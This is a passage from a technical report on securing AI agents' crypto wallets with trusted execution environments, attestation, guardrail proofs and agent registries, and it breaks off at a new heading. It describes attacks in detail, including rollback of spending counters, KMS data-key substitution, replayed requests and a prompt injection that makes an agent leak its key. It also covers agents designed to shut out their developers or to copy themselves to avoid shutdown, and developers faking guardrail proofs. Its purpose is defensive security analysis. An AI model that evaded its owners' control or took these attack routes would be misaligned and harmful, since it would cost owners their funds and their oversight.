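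2. A program called the Coordinator, outside the enclaves, receives the request and fetches the organisation's data from a database. The data bear a recent signature from an enclave called the Notarizer.
3. The Parser enclave reads the transaction, extracts details such as the recipient and the amount, and signs the result.
4. The Policy Engine enclave checks the agent's signature and the time, and rejects any request more than an hour old. It verifies the Notarizer's and Parser's signatures, applies the policies, and signs a ruling that contains the request and the decision.
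5. The Signer enclave verifies the ruling and the organisation's data. It decrypts the wallet's seed, derives the signing key from it, signs the transaction and discards the key.
6. The Coordinator sends the signature back to the agent.

The Coordinator carries every message between the enclaves, but each enclave knows the public keys of the enclaves it relies on. If the Coordinator changed the amount to $4,000, the agent's signature would no longer match. Turnkey therefore says that customers don't have to trust the Coordinator, the database or Turnkey's own administrators.

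The measurements cover the five programs, including the TLS Fetcher, which retrieves web pages, but not the policies, which are data. The Notarizer's signature prevents a database administrator from adding himself as a user or raising a limit. The administrator could instead restore an old copy of the data in which a dismissed employee still has access. To limit this, the Notarizer issues signatures that expire and keeps renewing them, so an old copy works only until its signature expires.

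Turnkey's trusted computing base is larger than that of a signer alone. For example, a fault in the Parser could make the Policy Engine approve a $40 payment while the Signer signs something else. Turnkey also relies on several employees to jointly supply the enclaves' secrets at start-up. Coinbase's Secure Signer checks the credential, applies the policy and signs within one program, which is easier to follow than five enclaves. But a fault in the policy code, or in the C library the program uses to contact KMS, could expose a key in the same memory.

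Under this design, the agent gets either a signature or a refusal. Turnkey's policies can also require approval from both a trading bot and a human, so that the bot cannot spend alone. AWS claims that even a fully compromised agent could not move funds outside the policy. This is true only if the agent is an ordinary user that cannot change the policies. Every organisation at Turnkey starts with one root user, whose requests bypass the policy engine. A developer who gives an agent the first credential he created, which belongs to the root user, gives it unlimited control. As the organisation grows, Turnkey recommends a root quorum, for example any two of three people, who together can remove the agent's user, export the wallet or delete the key.

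Companies also advertise protections without saying which run inside the enclave. Coinbase's *Introducing Agentic Wallets* promises limits per session and per transaction, and says the key is never exposed to the prompt or the language model. MetaMask's *Architecture* says the company's Agent Wallet keeps its keys in a TEE. It attributes the policy checks and scans for malicious transactions to "the wallet service" but does not say they run in the TEE. If they run outside it, customers have to trust MetaMask's servers to apply them.

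The Agent Wallet holds a suspicious transaction until the owner approves it, either in a phone app or by email. If the agent can read the owner's email, the phone app is the better choice. The wallet also lets users supply their own recovery phrase through an environment variable, which leaves the key where the agent can read it.

### The whole agent in the enclave

A signer with a policy can verify that a request carries the agent's credential, but not that the agent is still running the program its owner deployed. An intruder on the agent's server could rewrite the agent's instructions so that it pays only him, within the policy's limits. *Key Management for Autonomous AI Agents with Crypto Wallets* therefore proposes running the whole agent in a TEE, so that an intruder can neither extract the key nor change the agent's code. Alternatively, it suggests keeping the key on the user's phone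 or laptop, which would sign only if the server attached a mathematical proof, called a SNARK, that the agreed code had produced the transaction. This would not require a TEE, but producing such proofs for advanced language models remains very hard.

Zhou, Wang and Yin (2025), in *Dstack*, present a platform for running whole applications in confidential virtual machines. All three work for Phala Network, the company that develops it. A developer packages the agent as a Docker container, a common format for server software, and dstack runs it in a virtual machine protected by Intel TDX. As the machine starts, each component measures the next and records the result in a register:

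| Register | What it records |
|---|---|
| MRTD | The firmware with which the virtual machine starts |
| RTMR0 | The configuration of processors, memory and devices |
| RTMR1 | The Linux kernel |
| RTMR2 | The root file system, with the system's libraries and tools |
| RTMR3 | The application's container images and the key management service it uses |

A separate service, dstack-KMS, holds a root key and derives each application's keys from it, including an ECDSA key for signing. Because these keys do not depend on a particular chip, the agent can move to another machine and keep its wallet. A smart contract lists the hashes of the program versions that may receive the keys.

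When the agent's container starts, dstack-KMS checks the container's measurements against the contract and sends it the signing key. To make the $40 payment, the agent then fetches the invoice, consults the language model, builds the transaction and signs it, all in the same virtual machine. The host sees encrypted traffic and the finished transaction.

If the language model runs elsewhere, the agent sends it the invoice and acts on the answer. The model's provider could read the invoice or return an answer that names a different recipient. The agent would sign that payment, and its attestation would still be correct because its own code had not changed. The owner can avoid depending on the provider by running the model inside the protected environment. Zhou and colleagues point out that graphics processors with TEE support now make this possible for large models. The attestation then has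 to cover the model's weights and the graphics processor too.

Moving the agent inside the enclave does not hide the key from the agent. If the agent can run commands with access to the signer's files or memory, a prompt injection could make it print the key and send it out, as Kukuy's email did with OpenClaw. A confidential virtual machine does not limit what its programs send to the network. A developer can instead keep the key in a separate signer with its own policy and give the agent only a credential. The agent's virtual machine then protects that credential from the host.

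The trusted computing base grows to include a full Linux system, the container software, the agent's framework and every package and tool the agent uses. It also includes dstack-KMS. In the simpler of its two versions, every server holds a copy of the root key, so an attacker who breaks into one could derive the signing keys of all applications. The other version splits the root key, so an attacker would have to break into several servers. Zhou and colleagues treat developers and administrators as possible attackers, but assume that dstack's own components work correctly and exclude hardware attacks from this analysis.

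Whoever controls the smart contract can recover the wallet by approving a version of the agent that sends the money elsewhere. The contract may require several people to agree. If the owner gives up control of the contract, nobody can approve a new version to move the money or fix a fault.

| Design | What the measurement covers | What the agent can see | What the owner has to trust, besides the TEE | Who can revoke or recover the key |
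|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signer only | The signing program | Transactions and signatures | The signer, the key service and everyone who can send requests | Administrators of the key service |
| Signer and policy | The signer and the program that applies the rules | Its credential, signatures and refusals | Also the policy program and whoever can change the rules | The account's administrators, who can also replace the credential |
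| Whole agent, outside model | The agent's code and operating system | Possibly the key | Also the agent's packages and tools, and the model's provider | Whoever can approve new code |
| Whole agent and model | The same, plus the model if the image includes its hash | Possibly the key | Also the graphics processor and the software that runs the model, but no outside provider | Whoever can approve new code |

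A signer with a policy is the best starting point for an owner who wants an agent to spend his money. It limits losses even if an attacker takes over the agent completely, and the owner can still replace the credential. Running the whole agent inside the enclave makes more sense if the owner distrusts the company that hosts it, or if other people need evidence of how the agent makes its decisions.

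### Keys that no human can reach

Some developers want to show that even they cannot control the agent. On 29 October 2024, members of the AI company Nous Research and of Flashbots, a research group that works on Ethereum, launched TEE_HEE, an agent with its own X account and its own Ethereum key. Phala's *truth of AI Agent* calls it the first AI agent in a TEE. Nous Research's *setting your pet rock free* says the motive was that people who followed AI accounts such as Truth Terminal could not tell whether a human was choosing the posts, and that a developer's promise to forget a password proves nothing.

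The Ethereum key was easy to secure because the program generated it inside a dstack virtual machine and never sent it out. The X account was harder because it already existed and the developers knew its password. The program first checked that a separate email account had no recovery options, then took it over and changed its password. Next, it logged in to X, changed the password there, linked the X account to the new email address, removed the phone number and connected apps, and ended all open sessions. Finally, it requested an attestation that included the account's name. After that, the agent posted every 30 minutes, and the developers could no longer log in.

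TEE_HEE's developers had built in two limits. After seven days, the program printed the account's credentials to a log so that a human could take the account back. The agent also ran on a single machine, which the developers could switch off at any time. The language model ran outside the TEE, on a service called OpenRouter, which the developers said they trusted to answer honestly. TEE_HEE therefore offered evidence that its developers could not post in its name for a week, as long as the hardware stayed secure and OpenRouter relayed the model's answers faithfully. The post doesn't describe a similar release for the Ethereum key.

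A key that the agent's developer cannot reach has practical uses too. Strangers who put money into a fund managed by an agent would want to know that the developer cannot steal it. Zhou and colleagues treat the developer as an attacker with such cases in mind.

But the owner needs that same access when something goes wrong. If an attacker deceives the agent, or a faulty update makes it overpay, the owner can't take back the key or move the remaining money. Switching off the machine stops further payments, but if nothing else can recover the key, the remaining money stays in the wallet for good. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) proposes that before dealing with an agent, businesses check who can pause it, revoke its authority or remedy its mistakes. An agent whose key nobody can reach would probably fail that check.

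*Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026), a speculative paper about agents that outlive their owners, warns that responsibility would be spread among model providers, TEE manufacturers, computing networks and token holders, none of whom could stop the agent. But an enclave alone does not make an agent unstoppable, because whoever runs the machine can shut it down. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four levels of independence. At the second level, an agent earns enough to pay its own costs but depends on one host, so shutting down that host stops it however much money it has. At the third, it rents new servers and copies itself and its keys to them faster than others can shut the copies down. At the fourth, it also rewrites its own code as conditions change.

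Qu and colleagues consider such agents a near-term possibility but acknowledge that no fully independent one exists yet. If the keys come from a service like dstack-KMS, every new copy of the agent has to get them there, so whoever governs that service can still cut the agent off. Copies that pass the key directly to one another could not be cut off this way.

It is also unclear why a developer would want to give up control of a profitable agent. Qu and colleagues answer that independence protects the agent from platforms that suspend accounts, and that some people will release one as an experiment. They still expect developers to start with wallets that pay them a share of the profits. If such an agent causes harm, they suggest that it should be possible to freeze or seize its funds, and that those who materially enable its deployment or benefit from it should remain liable. But they note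 that nobody can disable a cryptographic wallet in the blockchain's protocol. A freeze would therefore have to come from a smart contract that holds the money or from a token's issuer.

The owner can keep a way to intervene without having access to the agent's key. Crossmint, which sells wallets for AI agents, describes one in *ai agent wallet architecture* in which a smart contract holds the money and accepts two keys. The agent's key stays in its TEE, and the owner's key gives him ultimate control over the wallet, so he can move the money if the agent misbehaves. He signs with his own key, so outsiders can tell his transactions from the agent's. This would have been enough for TEE_HEE's purpose of showing which actions came from the agent. It would not satisfy people who have entrusted money to the agent, because the owner could still take it.

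## What does attestation prove to someone dealing with the agent?

People who deal with an agent usually can't inspect its server, so they rely on what they can check from outside. Suppose an agent manages an investment fund, and a customer wants to deposit $1,000. The developer has published the agent's source code, which sends withdrawals only to the address a deposit came from. The agent sends the customer a signed message containing a deposit address and an attestation document from its Nitro Enclave. From these, the customer can establish which program signed the message, but not whether that program will invest the money well.

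### Tracing a signature to a program

An attestation document that lists only measurements tells the customer little about the message. The host could get a genuine document from the enclave and attach it to a message of its own. To prevent this, the enclave puts its public key in the document:

1. The enclave starts and generates a key pair. The signing key stays in its memory.
2. The customer sends a fresh nonce.
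3. The enclave requests an attestation document that contains the public key and the nonce. The hypervisor adds the measurements and signs everything together.
4. The customer verifies AWS's signature and certificates, compares the measurements with those of the published program, and checks the nonce.
5. The customer checks the signature on the message with the public key from the document.

The customer can keep the public key and verify later messages with it alone. A valid signature shows that a message came from the measured program, provided nobody else has the signing key. The hypervisor doesn't check where the public key came from, so the customer has to confirm from the source code that the program generates the signing key inside the enclave and never exports it. If the program accepts a key from outside, as AWS's sample Ethereum signer does, the developer could still have a copy.

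Without the nonce, an attacker who had extracted an enclave's signing key could keep presenting the old attestation document after the enclave shut down, until the document's certificates expired. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), a paper about relays between users and language models, describes binding both a nonce and the encrypted connection's key to the attestation, so that it applies to the connection in use.

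Customers can have an outside verifier check the attestation evidence, but they then have to trust that verifier as well. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) applies the terms of an internet standard to AI agents. In that standard, an attester supplies the evidence, a verifier checks it and a relying party, such as the customer, acts on the result.

The fund's wallet key is harder to link to a particular program because it survives restarts, and whoever administers the key policy can let another program recover it. The attestation document does not include that policy, so a different program could be signing with the wallet key next month. A key that the enclave generates at each start and never stores avoids this problem. The agent could use such a key for its messages, but the wallet key would still control the money.

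The enclave can also attest each message separately by putting a hash of the message in an attestation document. AWS's *Verify enclave counterparties with reproducible builds and cryptographic attestation*, written with the custody company Fireblocks, suggests this for enclaves that exchange messages through an untrusted relay. The recipient doesn't have to store a public key, but the sender needs a new document for every message.

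### Which measurements to expect

Unless the customer knows which program a measurement belongs to, the measurement shows only that the enclave runs some particular program, which might be malicious. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* therefore requires audited source code and a reproducible build, so that anyone who compiles the source gets the same measurements.

The customer should also compare more than one register. Sui's *Using Nautilus*, a guide from the Sui blockchain to running programs in Nitro Enclaves, lists the measurements of two example programs, one for weather data and one for Twitter. Both have the same PCR2, the register AWS assigns to the application's files, so a customer who compared only PCR2 could mistake one program for the other. In each example, PCR0 equals PCR1, which suggests Nautilus packs the application with the start-up files.

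When the developer releases a new version, the customer needs its measurements too. AWS and Fireblocks propose a notary, a service that stores the approved measurements and gives them to those who need them. It can require several authorised people, for example three out of five, to approve each addition. With a notary, customers don't have to update their own lists, but whoever controls it decides which programs they trust.

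### Proof that a guardrail ran

A guardrail is a program that checks an agent's inputs, outputs or actions against safety rules. Developers can falsely claim to use one, and users of a remote agent can't tell. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that lets developers prove they are using a guardrail.

The enclave image contains an open-source guardrail and a wrapper program that passes the agent's inputs, outputs and tool calls through the guardrail. The developer loads the agent after the hypervisor has measured the image, so the agent stays private. When the agent answers a question, the wrapper hashes the question and response together and requests an attestation document that contains the hash. The user computes the same hash, compares it with the one in the document, and checks the measurements against the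 published code. The agent doesn't need a signing key for this, because AWS signs the document containing the hash.

Jin and colleagues tested the system with OpenClaw agents that used OpenAI's GPT-5.1. They first simulated a dishonest developer's tampering by changing a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a random byte of the attestation document in 100, and the agent's response in another 100. Verification detected every change. These tests confirm that the software compares hashes and signatures correctly, but they did not include an attack on the enclave or an attempt to fool the guardrail.

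They also measured how much the enclave slowed the agent down with each of two guardrails. They tested Llama Guard 3, a language model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, on user messages from the ToxicChat dataset. The other guardrail, Loki, checks factual claims by searching the web. The table gives average times in milliseconds.

| Task | In the enclave | Without a TEE | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
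| Safety check with Llama Guard 3 | 547 | 421 | 30% |
| Agent's response in the safety test | 2,828 | 2,050 | 38% |
| Fact check with Loki | 20,408 | 15,964 | 28% |
| Agent's response in the factual test | 2,408 | 1,930 | 25% |
| Producing an attestation document | 98 | – | – |
| Verifying the document | 5 | – | – |

Encryption and the proxies that carry the enclave's network traffic caused the delay. Jin and colleagues report an average of 34%, which matches the two rows of the safety test. The average across all four comparisons is 30%. Times varied widely between runs, so these percentages are rough. Someone chatting with an agent would hardly notice an extra 0.1 seconds for attestation, but a fast trading agent might lose money by waiting.

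The server cost $0.192 per hour, 18.5 times as much as the $0.0104 for a small ordinary server that can run OpenClaw. The enclave needs the larger server because the operating system, the guardrail and their supporting software have to fit in memory. For an agent that runs around the clock, the difference is about $130 a month, which is a lot for a hobbyist's chatbot but little for an investment fund.

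The guardrails made many mistakes. Llama Guard 3 caught only 54% of the unsafe items, and only 59% of the items it flagged were unsafe. Its F1 score, which combines these two figures, was 0.56 out of 1. Loki, which spots false claims, had a higher F1 score of 0.76. A user could therefore receive valid proof that a guardrail had checked a response it should have blocked.

Jin and colleagues warn against interpreting or advertising their system as proof of safety. Because the guardrail is open source, a malicious developer can test responses on his own copy until he finds harmful ones that pass. In their example, a financial news agent gives misleading advice and still presents a valid proof. An agent that can run commands inside the enclave might also bypass the guardrail. To prevent this, they suggest that developers load only the agent's prompts, and no executable code, into the enclave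 after measurement.

A demonstration on the messaging service Telegram has further gaps. A user asks whether to put $20,000 of savings into a new crypto token, and the agent advises against it and offers an attestation. This version hashes only the response, so the attestation shows that the guardrail checked the answer but not which question the agent was answering. Jin and colleagues also don't describe a nonce from the user, so a dishonest developer might reuse an old answer.

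Users also have to check the hash themselves. In the printed conversation, the agent claims to have attested its exact response, but the attested text and the answer in the chat begin with different words. The figure may just be abridged, but if the texts did differ, verification would fail.

*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) describes a simulation in which a Trusted Platform Module signed a statement combining a nonce with a hash of the agent's result. Verification rejected a forged result. But a language model can give different answers to the same question, so the statement doesn't prove that the attested answer was the only possible one. A dishonest developer could ask it twenty times and present the answer he liked best.

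### What the measurement leaves out

The fund's customer may have verified everything correctly and still know little about how the agent will behave. Several things that affect its decisions are outside the measurement:

- An outside language model. In the guardrail experiments, the agent's model and Llama Guard 3 both ran on other companies' servers. The measured code can verify the certificate of the service it contacts, but not which model answers. A developer raised a similar objection in *ERC-8004*, a forum discussion of a proposed standard for agents, because the agent's signature did not cover its language model.
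- A private prompt. The developer could tell the agent to favour a token he owns, and the measurements would stay the same if he loaded this instruction after start-up. He could put the prompt in the enclave image instead, but customers could then rebuild the image only if he published the prompt.
- The truth of the inputs. Sui's example enclave gets the temperature in San Francisco from a weather service and signs it. If the service reports the wrong temperature, the enclave signs that too. A trading agent has the same problem with market prices.
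- Changes after start-up. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), a successful check is evidence of the software with which the remote system started. An attacker who later takes over the running program through a fault leaves the measurements unchanged.

Another approach is to attest what the agent does. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) proposes AEGIS, a system for agents on shared supercomputers. AEGIS attests whether an agent's observed actions stay within limits derived from its authorised job, which could reveal that the agent had opened files it did not need. Limits that define good investment advice would be harder to write.

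Different companies would also need a common format for this evidence. *AI Identity* (2026) found no widely adopted standard for records of agents' behaviour. In August 2026, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced that it had taken in TRACE, an open specification for hardware-attested evidence about AI agents as they run. Its supporters include AMD, Intel and Microsoft.

### Checking attestations in a smart contract

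A smart contract can hold the fund's money and pay out only when it receives a signature from an attested enclave. Access to the wallet key alone would then not be enough to take the money. Sui's Nautilus framework implements the necessary checks. The developer stores the program's expected measurements in a contract. When the enclave starts, it generates a key pair and supplies an attestation document that contains the public key. The contract verifies the document against AWS's root certificate, which is part of Sui's software, and stores the public key. After that, it only has to check ordinary signatures.

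In Nautilus, whoever deploys the contract can change the expected measurements. As with dstack's contract, the developer could therefore approve a program that pays him everything. A waiting period before each change would give customers time to withdraw their money.

Checking an AWS attestation on Ethereum is expensive because AWS signs its certificates with P-384, an elliptic curve for which Ethereum has no built-in operation. Marlin's *On-chain verification of AWS Nitro Enclave attestations* presents a contract that checks the certificates and the attestation document directly. Ethereum users pay for computation in units called gas. Espresso Systems, a blockchain infrastructure company, needed about 63 million gas for its own check when the contract had not processed any of the certificates before, compared with 21,000 for a simple Ethereum transfer.

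An Ethereum upgrade called Fusaka then changed the gas prices of some operations, and Espresso Systems found its method infeasible on networks built on top of Ethereum. Espresso now uses a program outside the blockchain to verify the attestation document and produce a zero-knowledge proof, a short mathematical proof that the program verified the document correctly. The contract checks only this proof.

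leanthebean (2026), in *Add hinted P-384 Nitro attestation verification for Fusaka*, describes a way to keep the direct check. Much of the cost comes from finding modular inverses. For a number b, this means finding another number, inv, such that b·inv leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by a fixed number m. Finding inv takes far more work than checking it. The caller therefore computes inv and sends it along, and the contract only has to multiply and confirm the remainder. A wrong value fails the check, so the contract doesn't have to trust the caller. The code was written for Base, one of the networks built on Ethereum, and its developers merged it in June 2026.

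*Secure Autonomous Agent Payments* (Acharya, 2025) proposes TIVA, a payment system that would combine attestation with proof of the user's consent. The user signs a credential that names the agent and what it may do, such as spending up to 5 ETH a day on cloud services. For a particular purchase, the user can also sign a mandate, such as one to buy up to three units of a product at $100 each from a named seller. A wallet contract would check the agent's signature and the mandate before it paid. For open-ended tasks, it would instead apply spending rules the user had set in advance. The agent could use zero-knowledge proofs to show that a payment was within the limits without revealing them.

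Attestation is optional in TIVA. If the user wants it, the wallet contract would also require an attestation document, or a signature from an enclave key on an approved list. The contract could then reject a payment from a modified agent even if the amount was within the limits. But an unmodified agent could still spend its daily allowance on something useless.

Acharya analyses TIVA's security without experiments and leaves a prototype for future work. His claim that a thief with the agent's key can do nothing without the user's signature seems too strong, because the agent may itself store the signed mandate, and a payment under the spending rules doesn't need a new mandate. A thief who could run his own program with the key could probably spend up to the limits, unless the contract also required attestation.

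### Attestation in agent registries

A customer also has to find the agent's attestation and learn who has checked it. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposes three public registries on a blockchain for this and other purposes. The Identity Registry gives each agent a number and a link to its description. The Reputation Registry records feedback from clients. The Validation Registry records independent checks of an agent's work, which can include attestation. In the August 2025 draft, a verifier contract would check the evidence from the TEE and post the result.

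In a later version, Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, the agent's owner requests a check, names the validator, and links to the evidence. The validator returns a score from 0 to 100. The standard doesn't specify which measurements the validator must accept or what a score of 80 means. Because the owner chooses the validator, he could name his own smart contract that always returns 100, so customers should ignore scores from validators they don't know. The standard also states that registration cannot guarantee that an agent's advertised capabilities work or are harmless.

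Only part of ERC-8004 was in regular use by mid-2026. The Identity and Reputation Registries have run on Ethereum's main network since 29 January 2026. Quicknode's *Contract addresses + ABIs* (2026) reported in April that the Validation Registry ran only on test networks, because the working group was still finalising how to handle TEE attestations. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed deployment of that registry on the main networks by 13 May. The standard was still a draft in July, according to the blockchain company 0G Labs (2026).

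An attestation posted to a registry could show which program an agent ran and what output it produced, but other agents would still have to judge whether the output was correct. Companies already promise more than this. Oasis' *ERC-8004*, an article promoting the company's own TEE framework, claims that a posted attestation gives other agents proof of what an agent is and what it has done.

A record of an agent's past work could help others judge it, but the existing records are unreliable. Xiong and colleagues examined more than 170,000 registered agents on Ethereum, Base and BNB Smart Chain. Depending on the network, only 3% to 15% had a valid description with at least one service that others could contact. Creating or destroying a reputation typically cost less than six cents. On Base, 91% of reviewers showed signs of being coordinated fake accounts. Excluding their feedback left 87% of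 the rated agents with no valid reviews.

OB-David's *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* found that about 95% of the agents registered on Ethereum's main network by 9 June 2026 had never received feedback from a client, though some may have worked for customers who left no trace on the blockchain. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* argues that an agent's identity should link its wallet and software version to its operator, permitted tasks and evidence of past behaviour. For the fund's customer, the operator's name may be the most useful of these, because an attestation document doesn't identify whom to hold responsible if the agent loses the money.

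## What can an attacker who controls the host still do?

An attestation document identifies the program inside an enclave, but not who controls the server around it. In its September 2024 review of the attack surface of Nitro Enclaves, Trail of Bits trusted only the hypervisor and assumed that an attacker had full control of the parent instance, including its kernel and the drivers that communicate with the enclave. Such an attacker could be an outsider with stolen administrator rights or a dishonest employee. AI agents have also broken into computer systems in 2026, so the attacker may be the agent itself.

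The design prevents an attacker who controls the host from accessing the enclave's memory, and KMS won't release the sealed key to an altered signing program. Both protections depend on the original program having no exploitable faults. Trail of Bits advises developers not to rely on Linux access controls inside the enclave, and to treat a compromise of any one component as a compromise of the whole enclave.

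The attacker still decides when the enclave runs, what reaches it and what happens to its output.

### Stopping the enclave

The host can shut down an enclave at any time, and nothing inside can prevent it. The signing key stays secret, but the agent can no longer sign. The $40 invoice would be paid late, but a trading agent that can't close a losing position could lose much more.

The attacker can also delete the encrypted signing key and the encrypted data key, which the host stores in the worked example above. If these are the only copies, the wallet is lost. In another review, published in August 2026 and covering the connection between enclaves and KMS, Trail of Bits points out that customers are responsible for backing up encrypted data keys. Extra copies add little risk, because only an approved program can decrypt them. With these backups, a separately administered standby server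 can take over, provided the key policy doesn't include PCR4.

An attacker with permission to delete the KMS key could make every backup useless. KMS deletes keys only after a waiting period, so Trail of Bits recommends choosing a period long enough for staff to react and setting an alarm for deletion requests.

A user who doesn't control the host can also stop a badly written signer. If the signer handles one connection at a time and never times out, a single user can block everyone else. If it accepts unlimited data, a user can fill the enclave's memory, which also holds its file system, and crash it. Limits on connection time and stored data prevent both attacks. The signer should also limit how many KMS requests a user can trigger, because AWS charges for each one and sets quotas.

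### Reading and altering the traffic

Everything that enters or leaves the enclave passes through the host. Encryption hides the content, but the attacker can still see when messages pass and how large they are. He also sees each signed transaction before it reaches the network, so he could buy a token ahead of a trading agent's large order.

The attacker can also withhold a signed payment. An Ethereum account numbers its transactions, and a failed transaction still uses up its number. Suppose the attacker withholds payment number 7 and tells the program that the network processed it but the transfer failed. If the program accepts this, it signs the payment again as number 8, and the attacker can broadcast both. The supplier then receives $80 instead of $40. To avoid this, the program should check the result over an encrypted connection to an Ethereum node that the attacker doesn't control.

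An attacker who can alter the traffic between the enclave and KMS could steal a signing key without reading the enclave's memory or changing its program. When the enclave requests a new data key, KMS encrypts the response with the public key in the enclave's attestation document. Anyone who sees the document can encrypt with that public key, so the attacker could replace the response with a data key of his own. The enclave would then encrypt its new signing key with the attacker's data key and give the result to the host for storage, where the attacker could decrypt it.

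Trail of Bits considers this basically unsolvable without a secure channel. The program inside the enclave has to open the connection to KMS itself, using TLS, the standard protocol for encrypted internet connections. It should accept only certificates from Amazon's certificate authority, whose own certificate should be included in the measured image. If a proxy on the parent opened the connection instead, the attacker could still make the substitution. TLS probably ends before the traffic reaches the hardware modules that hold the KMS keys, so in theory an AWS insider could still interfere.

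TLS doesn't protect the data that the host stores or the settings it supplies. Trail of Bits' KMS review describes several attacks on these, which would affect an agent's wallet as follows:

| What the attacker does | Condition | Result | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names a KMS key of his own | The program takes the key's name from the host | He can decrypt the data key and then the signing key | Put the key's full ARN in the image, send it with each request and compare it with the one in the response |
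| Swaps the stored keys of two wallets | Nothing ties each encrypted key to its wallet | The enclave signs with the wrong wallet's key | Have the enclave set an encryption context, a label without which KMS will not decrypt |
| Plants a signing key he already knows | He can call Encrypt or GenerateDataKey on the enclave's KMS key | He can take any money sent to the planted key's address | Withdraw these permissions from everyone but the enclave after set-up |
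| Reuses an attestation document | He has seen one less than five minutes old | He can obtain other KMS responses for the enclave and try to confuse its program with them | Send the document only over TLS and match each response to its request |

Some systems need the Encrypt permission permanently. Containment Chamber's *AWS Setup for Enclave* allows the signer's role to call Encrypt without attestation, because KMS doesn't support attestation conditions for that operation. Anyone with the role's credentials can encrypt their own data under the same KMS keys, so the enclave needs another way to check that a secret is its own.

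Bugs in the code that handles the traffic are even more dangerous, because they could let the host take over the enclave. AWS supplies a C toolkit, aws-nitro-enclaves-sdk-c, for connecting enclaves to KMS. Trail of Bits found vulnerabilities in it that the parent could exploit, and recommends other libraries. It also recommends keeping error messages generic, because detailed ones can help an attacker work out what is happening inside the enclave.

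### Influencing time and randomness

Setting the enclave's clock back might make the program accept expired TLS certificates, and setting it forward would reset a daily spending limit. On Nitro, the attacker normally can't do either, because the hypervisor supplies the time through kvm-clock. When Trail of Bits started an enclave without kvm-clock, the clock began at 30 November 1999. The attacker can't disable kvm-clock through the boot command line without changing PCR0.

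The attacker can influence the time the program uses if the program takes the date from a request, or from a time server it reaches through the host without authentication. Trail of Bits recommends checking that kvm-clock is active and using the Precision Time Protocol to synchronise with the hypervisor. For security decisions, the program should use Unix time, which counts seconds since 1970, because local time jumps back an hour when daylight saving ends.

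The hypervisor also supplies random numbers that the host can't see. If the program used a random seed from the host, the attacker could compute the signing key, or compute the secret number used in an ECDSA signature and derive the key from it. Trail of Bits recommends checking that Linux is using the hypervisor's generator, nsm-hwrng. The program should request random numbers through Linux's getrandom function, which draws on several sources.

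Programs often encrypt stored signing keys with AES-GCM, which requires a different nonce for each encryption under the same key. If a nonce repeats, the host can alter an encrypted signing key without detection. Trail of Bits' *A trail of flipping bits* explains how signatures the enclave makes with altered keys reveal the original key bit by bit. Its example is an enclave that creates signing keys on request and encrypts them all under one storage key with random nonces. The usual safety limit is 2^32 encryptions, but the enclave can't keep a reliable count across restarts.

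With properly random 96-bit nonces, this attack would need about 3.3 × 10^14 encryptions for an even chance of a repeat, which would take over 10,000 years at a thousand encryptions per second. Taking nonces from a stored counter is much riskier, because the host can return an old copy of the counter and cause a repeat at once. Encrypting each signing key with its own data key, as in the worked example, avoids both problems.

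### Sending requests with stolen credentials

The easiest way for an attacker to misuse the key is to ask the signer for a signature. If the signer accepts any well-formed request from the host, the attacker needs nothing else. If it requires the agent's credential, the attacker has to steal that first, which is easy when the agent runs on the same host.

An attack on Resolv, which issues the stablecoin USR, shows how much an attacker can steal with access to a company's cloud infrastructure. Resolv's service checks a customer's deposit and then authorises the creation of new USR with a key held in AWS KMS. According to CertiK's *Resolv Protocol Incident Analysis*, an attacker gained access to this key on 22 March 2026 by compromising Resolv's cloud infrastructure. The attacker deposited roughly $100,000 to $200,000 and created 80 million USR in two transactions. CertiK puts the loss at about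 $26.8 million.

Live Bitcoin News' *Inside Resolv's $25M Crypto Breach and the 80M USR Mint Attack*, a summary of the company's report, says access controls blocked the attackers' first attempts. They then found a role that could change the signing key's access policy. Neither the article nor the report mentions an enclave or a stolen copy of the key, so the attackers appear to have misused the key rather than stolen it. An enclave that signed every authenticated request would have had the same weakness. Its program would have had to compare the amount in each request with the customer's deposit to prevent the attack.

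Besides moving the agent to a separate machine, the owner can set the key policy to accept KMS requests only from his private AWS network. This makes stolen cloud credentials harder to use elsewhere, but it doesn't stop an intruder on the host, who is already inside that network.

An attacker who controls the host can still copy a genuine request and send it again. If the agent has authorised one $40 payment, the attacker might submit the same request ten times. The signer can give each request a unique number and refuse duplicates, but it then has to keep a record of the numbers it has already processed. After a restart, it has to load that record from storage outside the enclave.

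### Resetting a spending counter

A spending limit also depends on a stored record. Suppose the signer allows $500 a day and counts what it has spent. After each payment, it encrypts the date and the total and gives them to the host to store, because a Nitro Enclave has no disk. An attacker who can submit requests could get around the limit:

1. In the morning, he keeps a copy of the encrypted counter, which stands at $0.
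2. He requests payments totalling $500. The enclave signs them and hands over a counter that now stands at $500.
3. He restarts the enclave, which erases its memory.
4. When the program requests its stored counter, the host returns the morning's copy.
5. The program decrypts it, finds $0 and signs another $500.

In a rollback, the attacker restarts the enclave with an old copy of its saved data, including its spending counter. If each restart took a minute and allowed another $500 of spending, the attacker could spend $30,000 an hour until the wallet was empty. Encryption doesn't prevent this, because the genuine enclave encrypted the old copy and can still decrypt it. Adding a version number doesn't help either, because the enclave can't determine which version is the latest after a restart. Turnkey's expiring signatures limit how long an old copy stays usable, but a saved spending counter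 is out of date after the next payment, which can happen before the signature expires.

*Rollbaccine* (Chu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example in which an attacker gets unlimited guesses at a PIN. While the program is running, it can detect an old copy by comparing it with a hash in its memory, but after a restart it can't distinguish a rollback from an ordinary crash.

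The signer should also release a signature only after the new counter is safely stored. If it released the signature first, the attacker could stop the enclave before the counter was saved, and would not need an old copy. If the host handles storage, the signer cannot rely on the host's confirmation that the counter was saved.

An attacker can also run an old version of the program. *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* (2026) describes how an attacker can use an outdated version with a known fault to access data sealed under that version. On Nitro, this works if the key policy still lists the old PCR0 or relies on PCR8 alone. Removing the old measurements after each security update prevents this.

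### Running the same enclave twice

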